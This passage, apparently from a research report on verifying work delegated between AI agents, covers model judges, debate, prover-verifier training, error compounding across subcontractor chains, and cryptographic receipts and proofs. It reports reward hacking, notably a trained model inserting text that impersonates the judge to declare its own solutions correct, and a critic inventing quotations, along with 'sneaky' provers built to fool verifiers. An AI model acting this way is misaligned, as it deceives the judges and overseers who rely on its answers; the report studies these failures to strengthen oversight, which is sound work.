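The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results probably differ from Elasky and colleagues' partly because one debater in this experiment always had to defend the false statement, and a good argument for the wrong side can only mislead a judge that starts out right. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer, and a delegator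 should let its critic do the same.

In Khan and colleagues' reading task, true claims had an advantage over false ones, and it grew as the debaters became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a much weaker advantage for true claims in conversations between people and a single model. Models were just as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when the person was unsure, and falsehoods did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Someone who delegates a question because they don't know the answer is probably unsure, and has little protection against a persuasive error without an opposing debater.

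### Answers selected or trained to please the judge

A judge's error rate can rise once a model's answers adapt to that judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that have no reference answer to compare with, and points out that the gap between a judge's approval and the truth can be at most 1 minus the model's accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time can therefore gain at most 3 percentage points of undeserved approval, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40. Zhou also found the problem without training, when picking the answer the judge scored highest from several candidates, as a delegator might do after requesting ten answers.

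Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured this selection effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. On ten programming problems, selecting more strictly by the judge's score made the chosen answers more convincing but less often correct. When the judge also saw a critique of each answer, stricter selection improved accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most damaging of many critiques had no further measurable effect. The main tests used only 28 questions, and the judge had to give its verdict in a single token without reasoning first.

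Training a model against a judge puts much more pressure on the judge than using it for selection. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model soon learned to add passages in which it posed as the judge or a critic and declared the solution correct. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included such passages. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

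The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded using the true answers. But accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, while accuracy without one fell with further training. This matters on tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

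The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Instructing the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the reward favoured objections.

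These results suggest some precautions for the contract job that take little work. The agent can remove any text in an answer that addresses the judge, limit the length of critiques, and check every quotation with the text search described earlier before its judge reads it.

### Training models to give answers that are easy to check

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can train the subcontractor to write answers that a weak judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, do this by repeating three steps:

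1. They train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. They train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it also accepts.
3. They retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check a solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Clear writing therefore makes checking easier only if the model was trained to give correct solutions, and a delegator cannot tell from a single answer which kind of prover wrote it.

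Answers that are easier to check can also be less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. In Amit and colleagues' experiment with common divisors, the model that could prove most of its answers was 1.2 points less accurate than the one trained only to give answers. A loss of that size on the contracts would mean 12 more errors, so easier checking would have to expose at least 12 more to make up for it.

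*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. A solver, which the training leaves unchanged, finds the answer, and a second model learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, and the rewritten solutions looked clearer. In principle, a delegator could place such a translator between its own judge and any vendor. The researchers have not yet measured whether people check the translations more accurately. They also note that the original method may have lost accuracy partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof.

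## Splitting jobs and checking chains of subcontractors

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 contracts also wants to end the ones that are no longer needed. The agent, A, gives the whole job to a contractor, B, which reads the contracts and drafts the termination notices. B pays another model, C, to look up each supplier's address in a public company register. A never deals with C, yet a wrong address can make a notice invalid even if B read the contract correctly. The job also includes sending the notices, which the owner may be unable to undo.

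### The Google DeepMind delegation framework

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for such jobs. It describes each task by 11 characteristics, including how hard the result is to verify and how reversible the task's effects are. A delegator can give a coding task with good tests to an untrusted subcontractor, but open-ended research needs a trusted subcontractor or expensive supervision. The delegator can automatically reassign a reversible step that fails, but if a critical, irreversible step fails, it must stop the job or bring in a person.

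Under a rule called "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands out a task only if it has a precise check for the result. Otherwise, it splits the task until every part has such a check. For the notices, a text search can confirm the quoted clause, a program can recalculate the notice date, and a second lookup can confirm the address. The judgment that nothing else in the contract blocks termination has no such check, so that part goes to a person.

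When agent A delegates work to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and keeps a signed statement about it. B then sends A this statement with its own result. A checks B's work and confirms that B properly verified C's. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B holds C liable in turn. In long chains, an agent at certain points must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human owner for new authority.

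The weak point is how A verifies that B has checked C's work. A can confirm a signature in milliseconds, but the signature doesn't show that B looked at the work carefully. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's checking process. A could also require B to pass on C's full answers, then audit a random sample of them itself.

The framework is a proposal with no reported experiments. *DelegateEval*, by Li and colleagues, proposes ways to evaluate agent platforms and builds on the splitting rule, but it has no dataset or results yet. Other researchers have tested some of the components separately, including checks between stages and authenticated tool outputs.

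### How errors add up

Suppose the contracts pass through five stages: reading the scanned pages, separating the clauses, finding termination rights, applying the definitions, and writing the answer. Each stage makes an undetected error in 2% of contracts, and any one error spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the share of wrong answers is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

That is 96 wrong answers in 1,000, which would cost the owner $48,000 at $500 each. With 20 such stages, 33% of the answers would be wrong. If the same badly scanned contracts cause the errors at every stage, the overall error rate could be as low as 2%. But shared weaknesses make repeated checks less useful, as they do with votes, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that each additional checking stage tends to help less than the one before.

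### Where to put the checks

Checking after every stage does not always leave fewer errors than checking once at the end. If a check catches 80% of errors wherever it is placed, five checks that each cover one stage leave about 2.0% of the answers wrong, while a single check of the final answer leaves about 1.9%. Earlier checks are worthwhile if errors are easier to catch early, or if they save the agent from repeating a lot of work.

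Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to catch as they pass from one agent to the next. They built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. After the first stage, they altered 346 figures. In one example, they changed costs of $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The next agent used the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writing agent attributed the increase to supply problems. The reviewing agent, which had no access to the filings, approved the report.

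GPT-4o, also without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures right after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of this drop may be harmless, because later stages can leave out a false figure. In a second experiment, with a different model, only 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report when nobody checked for them.

In that experiment, a program compared the numbers with reference values after each handover and passed corrections to the next agent. This reduced the share of false figures in the final report to 16.2%. With a check only at the end, the share was 58.4%, but the comparison is uneven because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. A delegator also usually lacks the correct values to compare against. The first check caught nearly as many errors as all three together (75.4% and 76.9%), partly because every error was planted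 before it. In about a third of the cases it caught, the next agent left the figure out instead of inserting the correct one.

The experiment still supports checking a fact before another agent rewords it. In the contract job, A can expose an invented quotation by searching the contract for it, but once another agent has summarized the quotation, A has no exact wording to search for.

The other benefit, less repeated work, can be calculated. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider a job of n stages with a check after every k stages. If the check finds an error, the agent repeats the stages since the last check. The probability that k stages all succeed is (1 − e)^k, where e is the error rate per stage, so each stretch takes (1 − e)^−k attempts on average. If a check costs c times as much as a stage, the expected cost of the job, measured in stages, is

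(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^−k

For 20 stages with 2% errors and checks that cost half a stage, the results are:

| Check | Expected cost, in stages |
|---|---|
| After every stage | 30.6 |
| After every fifth stage | 24.3 |
| Only at the end | 30.7 |

In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the predictions were right about which interval was cheapest at every checking price that Zhao and colleagues tried. The formula assumes that the check catches every error. The tests used a program as the check, but a model acting as judge would miss some errors.

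### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Suppose one subcontractor correctly reports that clause 14.2 allows termination "after the Initial Period", and another correctly reports that the Initial Period is five years. Both answers pass their checks. But if the first answer reaches the next stage as "yes, clause 14.2", the condition is lost and the owner sends a notice three years too early.

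*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures this kind of loss. It changes only what one stage passes to the next, keeping the stages, the number of model calls and the budget the same. The pipelines lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at these handovers. A delegator that splits a job therefore still needs to check the combined result, and should pass on the original text along with any summary.

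Splitting can also make a job more reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved chains of mathematics problems more reliably step by step than in a single call, although the single call needed much less input. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes splitting furthest, with a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps, corrects errors at each one, and discards replies whose form suggests a mistake. Without correction, the system would need an error rate of about one in ten million per step to have a 90% chance of finishing a million steps. It succeeded because every step was small and had a well-defined result, unlike the question of how distant clauses interact.

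### Evidence that can travel up a chain

#### Signed receipts

B can send A a signed record of each step that B or C completed. These records are small and quick to check. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a bundle is 8.1 KiB for one handover and 49.4 KiB for 20, and a typical verification takes about 4 milliseconds. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. A still has to trust that the signer told the truth, and *CONTINUITY* likewise assumes that its validators are correct.

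Receipts are more informative when the software that runs a tool issues them, because a model can invent a tool call. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), this software signs the input, the output and the number of results with a key that the model can't read. A program then compares the model's claims with the receipts. On 1,800 test scenarios, it caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

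This protects B against its own model more than it protects A against B. Basu's system signs and checks receipts with the same secret key, so anyone who holds the key can forge one. In a chain of subcontractors, B would need a signature that A can check with a public key, and A would still have to trust B's software. When there are no trustworthy receipts, Basu's system fetches the cited web pages again, which exposed 78.4% of invented addresses. A receipt for a search that found nothing doesn't show that the agent searched for the right words.

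#### Logs

A log can cover the whole job, including failed attempts. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If B regularly sends A the latest hash, B cannot rewrite earlier entries undetected. But B can still record a false event or leave one out when it first writes the log, so A has to trust whoever writes the entries unless it can compare them with another party's records, such as C's invoices.

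#### Proofs that verify other proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so B's proof to A can also show that B checked C's proof and found it valid. A then has to verify only the last proof, however long the chain is. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) applies this to an agent's successive turns, so that each turn's proof also shows that the previous turn's proof is valid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts the time for such a proof at about 120 seconds.

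A simpler method combines several claims of the same kind into one proof. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a system in which an agent can prove, for example, that an amount is below a limit without revealing the amount. Combining 16 such claims reduces the total proof size from 10,752 bytes for separate proofs to 928 and roughly halves the checking time. However, a combined proof leaves a less detailed record than separate proofs, which document every handover.

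Soundness errors also add up along a chain, but they are so small that this hardly matters. If each of a hundred proofs has an error of 2^−100, their combined error is below 2^−93. The assumptions behind the proofs matter more. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) prove that a trace made of separately proved steps is secure only against attackers that every one of the proof systems can stop. If one step relies on trusted hardware, anyone who breaks that hardware can forge the whole trace.

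A also has to trust that the proofs are about the right statement. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes agents that turn a user's request into a proof about private data. If the agent picks the wrong statistical test, the proof is still valid, but it answers a question the user didn't ask. For the notices, every proof in the chain could be valid even though B applied a rule for "termination for breach" when the owner wanted "termination for convenience".

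Common agent protocols also lack a standard place for such evidence. Tomašev and colleagues point out this gap in Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that agents use to exchange tasks. They propose that each task list the required evidence in advance, so that a subcontractor that can't supply it declines the job. Gopalakrishna added a working field for proofs to both A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools.

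### Proving what a website or database returned

A proof of the model's run treats C's register entry as part of the input. It shows that the model processed the address correctly, even if C made the address up. The proof covers the value the agent committed to, which may differ from the value in the database. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The most direct remedy is for the database to sign its answers, but few websites do this.

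A recording of the web traffic is no substitute. An ordinary secure connection uses TLS, an encryption protocol in which the website and the visitor share the same session keys. C could therefore write a false reply and encrypt it exactly as the website would have. Web proofs, also called zkTLS, prevent this by bringing in a notary:

1. C and the notary open the connection to the website together. Each holds part of the key, so neither can complete the exchange alone.
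2. Only C can read the page. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents.
3. C shows A the relevant part of the page and keeps passwords hidden. A checks this part against the notary's signature.

The website doesn't have to change anything. Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for short requests to language models, and compared it with a proxy, a relay in trusted hardware that forwards the messages and vouches for them. The times are in seconds:

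| Model | Direct request | Through the proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The delay depends on the amount of text and hardly on the size of the model. It grows during a conversation because each request repeats everything said so far. The public notary in these tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes. A 3,000-token contract takes roughly 12 kilobytes.

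The proxy is faster, but it has access to the unencrypted messages, so it suits public data such as the company register. Grigor and colleagues used both methods in a trading agent. The agent fetched market prices through the proxy and used web proofs for its requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, because those requests contained a secret access key. A decision with a web proof took 5.8 seconds on average.

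Web proofs would be especially useful to a delegator for checking resellers. If B claims to pass on answers from a leading model, a web proof shows that the text came from the developer's server. A must still trust the developer to run the promised model, and trust the notary not to conspire with B and sign a false exchange. Splitting the notary's role among several organisations reduces this second risk.

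Even with an honest notary, B can ask the same question ten times and show A only the reply it prefers, or present an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers to make old proofs recognisable. A web proof can also be valid when the page contains false information, for example if a bribed supplier publishes a misleading notice address on its own website.

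### Proving a whole agent run

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs of the model's steps and its tool outputs into a single proof of the whole transcript, so a provider can neither swap the model nor invent a tool's reply. For output from a website, it uses a web proof. For a tool that runs on the provider's computers, such as a calculator, it proves that the tool's program ran correctly.

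An agent run contains many model calls, each of which repeats the earlier text. zkAgent proves one forward pass over the finished transcript, so it doesn't have to prove the repeated text for every call. Sable does much the same for a single reply.

The main test used GPT-2 and a 512-token transcript. At 0.40 seconds per token, the proof took about three and a half minutes. Xia and colleagues cite a newer figure of 0.30 seconds per token. Checking took 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for zkGPT, the earlier system. Wang and colleagues also proved a run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

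These results show that one proof can cover both the model and its tools, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Sable and FlashProve handle larger models, but they treat a tool's reply as part of the prompt, so checking that reply would also require web proofs or signed data.

If each of 1,000 proofs took as long to produce as the one in the coding example, one machine would need about 28 hours. That delay is acceptable for termination notices, provided B only drafts them and A holds each one until its proof passes.
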